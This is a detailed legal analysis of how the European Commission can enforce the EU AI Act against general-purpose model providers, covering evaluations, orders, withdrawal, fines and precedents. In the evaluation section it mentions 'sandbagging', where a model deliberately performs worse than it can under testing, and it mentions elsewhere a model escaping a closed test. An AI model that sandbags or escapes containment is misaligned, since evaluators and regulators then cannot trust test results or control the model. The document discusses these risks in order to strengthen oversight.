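In November 2026, three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to the European Council, which is made up of EU leaders. Their co-signatories included two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, the signatories want the Commission to follow up its requests with "the full escalation ladder", from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, such as their compute and test results.

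Some evidence supports the letter's case for a firmer approach. After a year of informal contact, many training summaries were still unpublished. In March, an AI Office official complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but the Office found them insufficient.

But the Commission did learn of those incidents early through dialogue. Companies might be slower to contact it if every private briefing led directly to a formal investigation. Many disputes about documents also concern how much detail the law requires, and a meeting can settle these faster than a fine that a company then challenges in court for years.

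The main weakness of informal dialogue is that it gives companies little incentive to be truthful. A company can be fined for answering a formal request falsely, but probably not for making a false statement in an informal meeting, at least not on that ground. So when the Office will rely on a fact discussed informally, such as the result of a safety test or the date a company learned of an incident, officials should ask about it again in a formal request. This gives a company that has been careless with the facts a reason to correct them, and it creates little extra work for an honest one.

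The Office could do this without abandoning dialogue, and Christoph recommended something close to it in May 2026. He suggested sending requests to every signatory as a routine check, which would expose gaps before companies came to see them as normal. The August round was similarly broad, though it reached companies selectively. Christoph also warned that if structured dialogues produced only vague assurances, providers would conclude that the Office was unwilling to confront them.

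The letter's call for verification is more urgent than its call for penalties. The Office needs little technical knowledge to fine a provider for a missing document, but it cannot punish a false compute figure unless it can show that the figure is false. Hiring people who can check such claims would make both dialogue and formal requests more useful.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have opened formal proceedings against any model provider. On 24 November, Uuk described it as still gathering information about incidents. The Commission could have opened proceedings without the public knowing, because the implementing regulation does not require it to announce them.

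Four months without a known case is not slow by the Commission's standards. Large platforms' duties under the DSA began in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first proceedings, against X, that December. Christoph notes that none of the early DSA cases led to a fine within the first year. A better early test of the AI Office's resolve will be how it treats any company that did not answer the August requests, since it needs hardly any staff to prove that a company did not reply.

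## Model evaluations, orders to comply and removal from the market

If a provider ignores a request for information, or its answer leaves the AI Office unsure whether the provider is complying, the Office can test the model itself. The Commission can also order the provider to correct the breach and, as a last resort, to take the model off the EU market. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the Commission has used any of these powers against a provider.

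### When the AI Office may test a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Office to evaluate a model on two grounds, after consulting the AI Board. The Office may check whether a provider complies with the Act if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel.

The compliance ground applies to every general-purpose model, including those without systemic risk. A small provider that cannot produce a technical file could therefore face an evaluation of its model even if nobody has suggested that the model is dangerous. But the Office must try to get the information under Article 91 before it can evaluate the model.

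Testing can replace only part of a missing document. Testers can measure a model's capabilities and how easily people can misuse it, but they can't reconstruct how the provider trained it or find out whether a copyright policy exists. An evaluation is therefore most useful when the missing document concerns capabilities or risks. If only the training summary is missing, an evaluation would be expensive and reveal very little.

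### What access the Commission can demand

Article 92 mentions access through APIs, which let other software use a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 specifies what this can include. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

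| Type of access | What it lets testers do |
|---|---|
| API | Send prompts and read the answers, as a customer would |
| Source code | Read the software behind the model |
| Weights | Examine the model directly and run their own experiments on it |
| Hosting infrastructure | See how the model runs in practice |
| System state | Inspect and change what happens while the model is working |
| Staff-level access | Use whatever access the provider's own employees have |

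The list is not exhaustive, but the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The Commission's decision must specify the technical means and a deadline. It can also set a minimum speed, which stops a provider from nominally complying by offering a connection too slow for thousands of tests.

Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, supports this deep access because testers who can only send prompts may miss serious risks. He cites an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, a research group that tests advanced models. METR warned that its set-up could not reliably detect "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. Uuk also wanted an explicit right to test models without their safeguards, since a model that refuses dangerous requests may still be able to fulfil them. The final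 text does not mention models without safeguards, but its open-ended list could cover them.

The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the tests, because the provider could otherwise read the testers' prompts and adjust the model to answer them better. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), a response from a trade association for technology companies, objects that logs are essential for security and that Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to protect those models. This objection is serious where testers have access to the weights, because if a hacker stole a tester's password while the logs were off, the provider might not notice that someone was copying the model.

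The regulation allows the Commission to demand that a provider switch off logging only "to the extent necessary", so the Commission could ask it to stop recording prompts and answers but keep security logs running. CCIA Europe suggests controlled test environments as another solution.

### Who does the testing

The Commission may appoint independent experts to test models on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through procurement or directly from the scientific panel. When it assesses their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must declare their interests.

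Uuk considers 12 months short, because the European Medicines Agency excludes experts who have worked in the pharmaceutical industry within the previous three years. But he recognises that few people can test advanced models and that many of them work for the companies concerned. So he proposes letting experts move directly from industry until August 2028, with stricter rules after that. This seems a sensible compromise, provided nobody tests a former employer's model.

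CCIA Europe opposes appointing experts directly from the scientific panel, partly arguing that the Act does not task the panel with conducting evaluations. This argument is weak because Article 92(2) expressly names the panel as a source of experts. CCIA Europe's concern about impartiality is more convincing, since a panel member who voted for an alert about a model could later have to judge whether that alert was justified. The Commission would do better to choose someone else.

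The Office still seems to be working out its methods. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on "embedded" evaluations, in which testers would presumably work inside the company. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside leading laboratories. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. These tests were apparently not conducted under Article 92.

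### What the Commission can order

An evaluation only gives the Commission information. To make a provider change something, the Commission needs Article 93, which lets it "request" measures. These requests are in effect orders, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the following measures "where necessary and appropriate":

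| Paragraph | Measure | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| 93(1)(a) | Comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None |
| 93(1)(b) | Reduce a risk | An Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level |
| 93(1)(c) | Restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it | None |

Article 93(1)(a) covers the technical file, the information for downstream providers, the copyright policy, the training summary and the EU representative. It does not cover notification under Article 52 or any of the duties in Article 55. The Commission therefore cannot use it to order a provider to notify a model or to send an overdue incident report. This omission is odd because those duties apply to the most capable models. By contrast, Article 91, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, refers to documents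 under Article 55.

Recital 164, which Springlex reproduces, refers more broadly to orders to enforce "the obligations" of providers. But a recital can only help to interpret unclear wording, and the reference to Articles 53 and 54 is clear.

The Commission can get around most of this gap:

| What is missing | What the Commission can do instead |
|---|---|
| Notification | Designate the model itself |
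| Incident report | Request the same facts under Article 91 |
| Written account of safety tests | Order a complete technical file, which must describe the tests if the model poses systemic risk |
| The safety tests themselves | Evaluate the model, then order the provider to reduce any serious systemic risk |

The Commission can also fine the provider in each case. The gap causes the most trouble when the provider never did the safety work, because the Commission must complete an evaluation before it can order the provider to reduce the risk.

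Read literally, Article 93(1)(c) would let the Commission withdraw a model because its provider had not published a training summary, since the provision is not tied to a particular duty and requires no evidence of danger. The only safeguards are the requirement that the measure be "necessary and appropriate" and the general EU principle of proportionality.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. For models, withdrawal would presumably mean that the provider stops supplying the model in the EU, while recall would also end existing customers' use of it. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can do both quickly by closing accounts. The provider of an open model can do little more than delete the download page.

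### Dialogue, commitments and the right to be heard

The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting access to a model or ordering a measure. Before an evaluation, it can use the dialogue to ask about internal tests and safeguards. Good evidence from the provider may make the evaluation unnecessary.

Before the Commission issues an order, a provider of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, under which companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour.

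This kind of settlement is not available for missing paperwork. If a company promises to publish its training summary by March, the Office can informally agree to wait, but the promise cannot be made binding under Article 93. For AI systems, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets a company offer binding commitments to comply with any relevant provision. The same company could therefore settle a case about its chatbot, but not one about missing documents for the model behind it.

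The Omnibus also expressly allows fines for breaking a binding commitment about an AI system, but Article 101 has no equivalent for models. If a model provider breaks its commitment, the Commission can reopen closed proceedings or order the measure the provider had promised. To impose a fine, however, the Commission would probably have to show that the provider had also broken the Act or ignored that order.

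Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how the provider can challenge it. It must normally give the provider at least ten working days to comment before acting. In urgent cases it can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The provider can go to the EU courts, but doing so does not automatically suspend the measure.

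### Does the Act allow interim measures?

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. The Commission must make a prima facie finding of an infringement, based on a first look at the evidence. The matter must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

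A missing document does not meet the urgency condition by itself, but it could count as the infringement. Suppose researchers show that a model gives effective help with attacks on hospitals, and its provider has no technical file. The Commission might need months to prove that the provider neglected its safety duties, but could establish in a day that the file is missing. It could then use the missing file to show an infringement and the researchers' findings to show urgency. A court might object that the breach had too little to do with the danger.

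It is doubtful that the Commission had the power to create interim measures. CCIA Europe argues that they go beyond the Act, and that an implementing regulation cannot add powers to the law it implements. The regulation's text supports this argument. It cites Articles 92(6) and 101(6) in particular as its legal basis. These authorise detailed rules on evaluations and on proceedings that may end in a fine. An order to keep a model off the market before such proceedings begin fits neither category. The regulation's recitals and its article on subject matter do not mention interim measures. By contrast, legislators wrote this power into the DSA itself.

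The Commission has two reasonable replies. The first is that Article 93 already allows it to restrict or withdraw a model without opening proceedings, and Article 94 lets it act before a hearing in urgent cases. Article 5(3) shares much of its wording about urgency with Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, so it could be read as describing a quick way to use an existing power. The second reply relies on *Camera Care* (1980), a competition case in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures, although the regulation at the time did not mention them, because its final decisions might otherwise come too late to be effective.

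These arguments probably suffice for a temporary restriction or withdrawal in a real emergency, but they are weaker for other measures. If the Commission used Article 5(3) to make a provider add safeguards, for instance, it would avoid the evaluation that Article 93(1)(b) requires. *Camera Care* helps less here, because the Court inferred the power to order interim measures from a general power to end infringements, and Article 93 is more specific.

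The Commission would be wise to base any urgent withdrawal on Article 93 as well. That would make the order easier to enforce, because Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure under Article 93 but does not mention interim measures.

Uuk supports interim measures but calls it arbitrary that the Commission can order them only before it opens proceedings. This limit remains in the final text, so the Commission will have to use Article 93 instead if a danger is discovered during an investigation.

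### What industry changed in the draft

The Commission published its draft of the implementing regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. CCIA Europe's response and the draft wording that PPC Land (2026) quoted make it possible to trace what changed:

| CCIA Europe's objection | Final text |
|---|---|
| Fourteen days is too short to answer preliminary findings; providers need at least four weeks | At least 21 days |
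| The 50-page limit on that answer should allow exceptions | Limit unchanged, with no exception |
| The Commission should demand more than API access only as a last resort | Access must suit the evaluation's objectives, but the list of possible access is still broad |
| Providers should not have to "disable and remove" logging | Providers may have to "disable" it |
| Providers cannot object to an expert | They can submit reasoned objections |
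| The Commission can reopen closed cases "at any time" | The words "at any time" are gone, but the list of grounds is still open-ended |
| Providers have no say in how they share real-time data | The Commission may invite them to propose other methods |
| Interim measures exceed the Act | Provision kept |

Industry gained more on procedure than on the powers themselves. The new minimum of 21 days is halfway between the draft's minimum and the one CCIA Europe wanted. The right to object to an expert is useful because a provider may know of an expert's links to a competitor that the Commission has missed. However, under the regulation, the Commission can dismiss an expert on this basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria, which is a very high standard.

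CCIA Europe's demand that access be a last resort was only partly justified. Article 92 requires the Office to find the available information insufficient before it tests for compliance, but not before it investigates systemic risks. A general last-resort rule would therefore have narrowed the Act.

Uuk also wanted a duty to publish a summary of the results, but the final text contains none, so the public may never learn that an evaluation took place. For AI systems, the Omnibus requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on non-compliance and commitments.

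### A provider that ignores an order

Suppose a company sells access to a model that it trained with 10^24 operations. The model does not pose systemic risk, and nobody has reported any harm from it. The case might develop like this:

| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January | The Commission requests the technical file, with 30 days to reply |
| 10 February | The company replies that it never wrote one |
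| 22 February | The Commission tells the company that it plans to order a complete file and invites comments |
| 8 March | The ten working days for comments end |
| 15 March | The Commission orders the company to produce the file within 60 days |
| 14 May | The deadline passes without a file |

Article 93 sets no deadline for complying with an order, but 60 days seems fair for a model of this size. The Commission could have started proceedings for a fine in February without issuing an order first, since the company had admitted the breach. The advantage of the order is that it specifies exactly what the company must produce and by when, so after 14 May the company can hardly claim that it misunderstood the duty.

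The Commission can now fine the company on two grounds, the missing file and the ignored order. The AI Office can also evaluate the model, because the information it has is clearly insufficient. If the tests show that the model is as capable as the most advanced ones, the Commission can designate it as posing systemic risk. If they show nothing unusual, the Office has much less reason to worry about the model, although the company still has no file.

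### When would removal be proportionate?

Under EU law, a measure is proportionate if it suits a legitimate aim, no milder measure would work as well, and its disadvantages do not outweigh its benefits. Withdrawing the model on 15 May would fail this test because the Commission has not yet tried a fine. It would also harm the company's customers, who did nothing wrong and might have to rebuild their products around another model. EU product law generally gives a company a chance to correct faulty paperwork before its product is banned.

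Whether removal could become proportionate later depends on why nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. If the Office has tested the model thoroughly and found nothing serious, removal would almost never be justified, because a fine puts pressure on the provider without hurting everyone who relies on its model.

The answer changes if the company also refuses to let the Office test the model. The Office then has neither documents nor test results, and the company is responsible for both gaps. It should not benefit from a lack of evidence that it caused itself. The Commission could reasonably respond in stages:

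1. Fine the company for the missing file, the ignored order and the refusal of access.
2. If it still refuses, stop it from supplying the model to new customers in the EU.
3. If that also fails, order a full withdrawal, with several months' notice so that existing customers can switch.

Recall should require evidence of danger, because it would cut off existing customers at once. The Commission also appears to favour restraint. Cornelißen reports that on 11 September 2026, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission's spokesman said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary".

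Whether removal is proportionate also depends on which document is missing. A missing technical file, or a missing risk assessment for a systemic-risk model, can hide a safety problem. A missing training summary mainly harms rights holders, and withdrawing the model would not tell them whether the provider had used their work. It is hard to imagine a case in which removal would be proportionate to that breach alone.

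A missing EU representative could justify a restriction sooner if the provider also had no assets in the EU, because the Commission might be unable to collect a fine. But such a provider might ignore the restriction too. Article 93 applies only to providers, so the Commission could not use it to make a cloud company or an app store stop offering the model.

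## Fines: how they are decided, how large they can be and what precedents exist

Fines are the only penalty the Commission can use against every procedural breach in Chapter V, including failures to notify and to report incidents, which Article 93 orders do not cover. As of early December 2026, the Commission had announced no fine against a model provider. The best evidence of how it might use this power is the wording of Article 101 and the fines it has imposed under other EU laws.

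### The four grounds

In the text of Article 101 published by the European Commission, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- infringed "the relevant provisions" of the Act
- failed to comply with a request under Article 91, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- failed to carry out a measure under Article 93
- failed to give access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92

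One missing document can lead to several infringements. If a company never writes a technical file, ignores a request for it and then ignores an order to produce it, the Commission has three grounds for a fine. Article 101 does not specify whether the maximum fine applies to each infringement or to all of them together.

The Commission can fine a company for negligence, so it does not have to prove that the company meant to break the law. The European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) shows how it applied the same test under a merger law. The Commission called Facebook "at least negligent" because its staff knew the true facts, and the company knew that those facts mattered to the investigation and that it had to report them correctly.

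On this reasoning, the company in the earlier example that notified 51 days late was probably negligent. It counted two weeks from the wrong day, but the Commission's guidelines explain which day to count from, and a company that can afford 10,000 chips has the resources to check the guidelines. A provider has a better defence if the law is unclear. For instance, a company that did not report a model's escape from a closed test could point out that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applied.

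When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and must give credit for commitments under the code of practice. The fine must be proportionate but also "dissuasive". Article 101 contains no formula or starting amount, so a provider can calculate the maximum fine but not the likely one.

The article also does not provide for a formal reprimand. If a provider submits a notification three days late and the delay does no harm, the Commission can impose a small fine or choose not to pursue the matter, but it has no express power to record the breach in a decision without a fine. For AI systems, the 2026 amendments do provide for decisions that only establish non-compliance.

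### The maximum fine

The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits meet where 3% of turnover equals EUR 15 million:

15 million ÷ 0.03 = 500 million

Below a turnover of EUR 500 million, the fixed amount applies. Above it, the percentage does.

| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
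|---|---|---|---|
| EUR 5 million | EUR 150,000 | EUR 15 million | 300% |
| EUR 400 million | EUR 12 million | EUR 15 million | 3.75% |
| EUR 500 million | EUR 15 million | EUR 15 million | 3% |
| EUR 50 billion | EUR 1.5 billion | EUR 1.5 billion | 3% |

The rule is harsh on very small companies, at least on paper. For AI systems, Article 99 of the Act limits fines on small and medium-sized companies to whichever of the two amounts is *lower*, and the 2026 amendments extended most of that protection to somewhat larger firms. Article 101 has no such limit, so only the principle of proportionality protects a start-up with a turnover of EUR 5 million from a fine of three times that amount. That should be enough in practice, since a fine that bankrupts a company for failing to file a form would be hard to defend in court.

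Article 101 sets a single maximum fine of 3% of turnover or EUR 15 million for all the grounds it lists, including ignoring a request for information from the European Commission and refusing it access to a model. The Commission mentions no lower tier in its guidelines. Some commentary wrongly gives a lower maximum for these two failures, such as Christoph's figure of 1% of turnover or EUR 7.5 million. The mistake probably comes from Article 99(5), which sets the lower figures for false information about AI systems. A company with a turnover of EUR 50 billion risks a fine of up to EUR 1.5 billion for not replying, rather than EUR 500 million.

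It is less clear whose turnover counts. Article 101 refers to providers' turnover and does not mention corporate groups. Christoph uses Alphabet's turnover for Google, which gives a maximum of more than EUR 9 billion. But a group could develop its models in a subsidiary with hardly any revenue, and if only the subsidiary's turnover counted, the maximum would fall to EUR 15 million. In competition cases the Commission counts the whole group's turnover, and it would probably try to do the same here.

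The European Commission does not always use the widest possible revenue figure when it sets a fine. When it fined Elon Musk's social network X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), it did not base the fine on the revenues of his other businesses, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025).

The choice of turnover year also matters for companies that grow quickly. In competition law, the "preceding" year is the one before the decision, not the one before the breach. If the same applies here, a company whose turnover grows from EUR 400 million at the time of the breach to EUR 4 billion at the time of the Commission's decision would face a maximum fine of EUR 120 million instead of EUR 15 million, which gives it a reason to settle early.

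### From opening to decision

The European Commission set out the procedure in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. The Commission opens formal proceedings when it is considering a fine, and the regulation sets no deadline for finishing them.

Take the company from the previous section that had still not produced its technical file by 14 May 2027, despite an order. Its case might continue like this:

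| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | The Commission opens proceedings |
| 1 September | It sends the company its preliminary findings |
| 22 September | The shortest period it can allow for a reply ends |
| December | It fines the company or closes the case |

Preliminary findings are the Commission's written statement of the suspected breach. The provider has at least 21 days to answer and can ask for more time before the deadline passes. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives later. The answer can be up to 50 pages, with at most 4,700 characters per page, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. That is ample for a case about a missing technical file but could be tight for a dispute about whether a company tested its model properly.

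The answer must be correct and complete. The Commission could arguably fine a provider for lying in it, because the ground for fining false information is not clearly limited to answers to Article 91 requests.

The provider sees the file only after the preliminary findings, so reading it takes up part of the time for replying. It gets all the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file unredacted, except for the Commission's internal papers and correspondence between authorities. These advisers may not tell the provider what is in those documents. If they think the provider needs to see a particular one, they have one week to ask for a version it can read.

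EU competition cases use similar arrangements, but they may work less well for AI. The engineers who built a model are usually best able to find a mistake in its evaluation, but they cannot see the unredacted file. An outside expert may not know that a strange test result came from a setting that the company changed the week before. Providers will probably ask often for versions of test data that their engineers can read, and the Commission should agree when the data reveal nothing about a competitor.

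The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing, so the provider makes its case in writing. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a decision. It can reopen them later, for example if it discovers that the provider gave it false information.

A provider can challenge a fine in the EU courts, which have "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount. The judges can replace the Commission's figure with their own instead of only checking whether the decision was lawful. They can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

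### The five-year limit

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If a breach continues, the period starts only when the breach ends, so a provider cannot avoid a fine by leaving a required document unwritten for five years.

The company that notified 51 days late ended its breach on 10 March 2027, so the Commission has until 10 March 2032 to fine it. Any step in an investigation of that breach, such as a request for information, starts a new five-year period. A request sent on 1 June 2031 would move the deadline to 1 June 2036. Further steps can extend it again, but not beyond 10 March 2037, ten years after the breach ended. Time spent in court does not count towards the ten years.

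A routine questionnaire may not restart the limitation period, because a step that restarts it must concern particular conduct for which the Commission could fine the provider. A company that received the same general questions as 30 others in August 2026 could argue that the Commission was not yet investigating anything specific. Officials can avoid this dispute by naming the suspected breach in a follow-up request.

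A provider that hides a false statement for long enough may escape a fine for it, because the five-year limitation period runs from the conduct, not from its discovery. The provider will argue that the infringement was complete on the day it sent the false answer. If a former employee reveals six years later that a safety test was invented, the Commission may be too late to fine the company for that answer. It could still act if the lie concealed a continuing breach, such as a failure to carry out the tests at all.

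Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and this period can also restart.

### Breaches between August 2025 and August 2026

The duties in Chapter V began to apply a year before the power to impose fines. Article 113 excluded Article 101, which contains that power, from the August 2025 start date, and the 2026 amendments kept that exception, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. A provider that broke the law during that year therefore could not be fined at the time.

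The European Commission says in its guidelines that from 2 August 2026 it will use fines against providers "who are not fully compliant on that date". This partly answers whether it can fine such breaches now, as it suggests that the answer depends on whether the breach was still going on on that date.

Suppose two companies should each have notified the Commission of a model by 16 August 2025, but one did so on 1 July 2026 and the other on 1 October 2026. The first was more than ten months late, but it complied before the Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026. Fining it would conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the offence took place. The Commission can probably fine the second company, because its breach continued for 60 days after the power took effect.

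The duty to notify continues after the deadline passes, and the AI Office still needs the information. The second company would therefore be unconvincing if it argued that its breach was complete when it missed the deadline in 2025 and that everything after that was only a consequence.

It is harder to decide how many days count towards the fine. The company was 411 days late, but only 60 of those days fell after 2 August 2026. The Commission's safest course would be to base the amount on those 60 days and use the earlier period only as evidence of negligence, since a company that has had a year to prepare has little excuse.

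By the same reasoning, Google seems unlikely to be fined for any delay in publishing its summary for Gemini 3 Pro, because the summary appeared before August 2026. OpenAI could dispute that the Act required it to report the RubyGems incident. If the Act did require a report, OpenAI's failure to make one may have continued into the period when fines are possible.

### Daily penalties for AI systems but not for models

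A periodic penalty payment grows each day until the company complies. It works well when a document is missing, because the company can stop the increase by producing the document. A one-off fine works less well here, since the company owes the same amount whether it complies the next day or the next month.

The Commission probably cannot impose periodic penalty payments on model providers. The sentence in Article 101 that grants the power to penalise them refers only to fines. The article mentions periodic payments once, in the sentence about how to fix the amount, and the implementing regulation sets time limits for them. A court is unlikely to accept that legislators created a separate penalty through a passing mention, and an implementing regulation cannot create a power that the Act does not grant.

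Legislators provided clearly for daily penalties where they wanted them in the AI Act. The 2026 amendments added Articles 75a to 75d (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database), which apply to AI *systems* that the AI Office supervises directly, mainly those built by the same corporate group as the underlying model and those in very large online platforms or search engines. The Office can impose daily penalties to make a company answer a formal request for information, submit to an inspection, keep a binding commitment or obey a decision.

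Article 75c caps the payments at 5% for each day, but its wording leaves unclear whether "average daily" describes turnover as well as income. The most sensible reading is 5% of an average day's turnover. For a company with EUR 50 billion a year, that is:

50 billion ÷ 365 × 0.05 ≈ 6.85 million euros a day

For a company with EUR 400 million in annual turnover, the penalty is about EUR 55,000 a day. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, describes the equivalent DSA penalty as up to 5% of *annual* turnover per day. On that reading, a company with EUR 50 billion in annual turnover could owe EUR 2.5 billion a day, which would add up to a full year's turnover in 20 days. Courts would be unlikely to consider that proportionate.

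The two sets of rules differ in other ways too:

| | General-purpose models | AI systems under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum for most breaches | 3% or EUR 15 million | 3% or EUR 15 million |
| Maximum for false answers | 3% or EUR 15 million | 1% or EUR 7.5 million |
| Lower maximum for smaller companies | No | Yes |
| Daily penalties | Not clearly | Yes |
| Company can have to pay the costs of supervision | No provision | Yes |

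The AI Office can fine a company more for a false answer about a model than for one about a chatbot, but it has less power to make the company answer questions about a model at all.

The amendments also strengthen the view that model providers had to answer the Commission's first questions, sent in August under the title "Simple request for information". For AI systems, Article 75a distinguishes simple requests from formal decisions and requires the Office to say that answering a simple request is voluntary. Legislators did not add the same distinction to Article 91.

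The result is odd in OpenAI's case. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026, according to Peers. Daily penalties are therefore available against OpenAI under the DSA, and also under the AI Act for ChatGPT as an AI system. But if OpenAI failed to produce the technical file for the model inside ChatGPT, the Commission would have to rely on ordinary fines.

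The Commission can partly make up for this by issuing a new order with a short deadline after each refusal and imposing a new fine each time. But every fine requires preliminary findings and at least 21 days for a reply, so this approach would be slow. A better solution would be to add one sentence to Article 101 when legislators next amend the Act.

The Commission is still working out the detailed procedure for AI systems. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission published draft rules with a similar five-year limit in October 2026 and planned to adopt them by the end of the year.

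### What the Commission has fined before

The Commission has fined companies for procedural breaches under its merger rules for many years and has more recently fined platforms under the DSA. The main cases are:

| Company | Year | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 2017 | EUR 110 million | Misleading information in a merger review |
| Altice | 2018 | EUR 124.5 million | Going ahead with a takeover before approval |
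| General Electric | 2019 | EUR 52 million | Incorrect information in a merger review |
| Sigma-Aldrich | 2021 | EUR 7.5 million | Misleading information in a merger review |
| X | 2025 | EUR 120 million | A misleading design and two failures of transparency |
| Temu | 2026 | EUR 200 million | An inadequate risk assessment |

Facebook's case is the closest precedent for a false answer under the AI Act. When it bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. It repeated this in reply to a request for information. In 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities, and the Commission found that automatic matching had been technically possible all along.

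The false statements had not changed the outcome, because the European Commission had also assessed the merger on the assumption that matching was possible. It still fined Facebook because it had lacked relevant information during the review. A model provider that gives a false answer about its model therefore cannot expect to escape a fine by showing that the model was safe.

The Commission reduced Facebook's fine because the company admitted the infringement and gave up its rights to see the file and have an oral hearing. The fine was roughly 0.4% of Facebook's turnover, and the law allowed up to 1%. The same percentage would be about EUR 200 million for a company with a turnover of EUR 50 billion.

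General Electric (GE) told the Commission in January 2017 that it was not developing any offshore wind turbine more powerful than its existing 6-megawatt model. According to the trade magazine Windtech International, the Commission learned from a third party that GE was already offering customers a 12-megawatt turbine. GE withdrew its notification and filed a corrected one, but the Commission still fined it two years later.

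The European Commission's *Opinion of the Advisory Committee on Mergers* (2019) records that national experts agreed GE had acted negligently. The fine was about 0.05% of GE's turnover, a much smaller share than Facebook's fine was of its own. The case also shows how the AI Office might discover a false statement about a model through a provider's customers, since a provider that denies developing a more capable model may already have described it to them.

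Altice's case is the closest to a missed deadline. BloombergQuint's *GE Fined $58 Million as EU Cracks Down on Bad Merger Info* describes it as part of the same effort to protect merger control. The EU courts later reduced Altice's fine slightly. The case is only partly comparable to releasing a model before notifying the Commission, because a merger, unlike a model, needs approval.

Not every procedural fine is large. Sigma-Aldrich, an American chemical maker, paid a fine of EUR 7.5 million in connection with its takeover by a German competitor. CMS's *EU Commission enforces obligation to provide correct and complete information* lists this fine with those on Facebook and GE.

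The DSA cases concern duties more like those in Chapter V. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the decision against X was the Commission's first finding of non-compliance under that law. The Commission found that X's paid blue checkmark misled users about who was behind an account, that its advertising archive was hard to use, and that it had obstructed researchers' access to data.

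X had 90 working days to correct the problems with the archive and the data, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The archive is a useful comparison for the training summary. X did publish an archive, but the Commission decided that its quality was too poor. A provider whose training summary contains only vague phrases could face the same objection.

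The Commission's fine against Temu, an online marketplace, is the best guide to how it might treat a weak risk assessment for an advanced model. Temu's 2024 assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). A model report that discusses the risks of AI in general, with few tests of the model itself, would have much the same fault.

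Temu then had until 28 August to submit a plan for correcting the breach and could face daily penalties if it failed to comply, as Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains. The Commission accepted the plan in October, and The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that it includes a new risk analysis specific to Temu's platform. Article 101 of the AI Act has no such follow-up procedure, so the Commission would have to combine a fine with a separate order under Article 93.

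Breaches that directly harm people may draw larger fines. In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress EUR 550 million, the largest DSA fine until then, for failing to stop the sale of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*). But three DSA fines on companies of different sizes are too few to establish a scale of fines.

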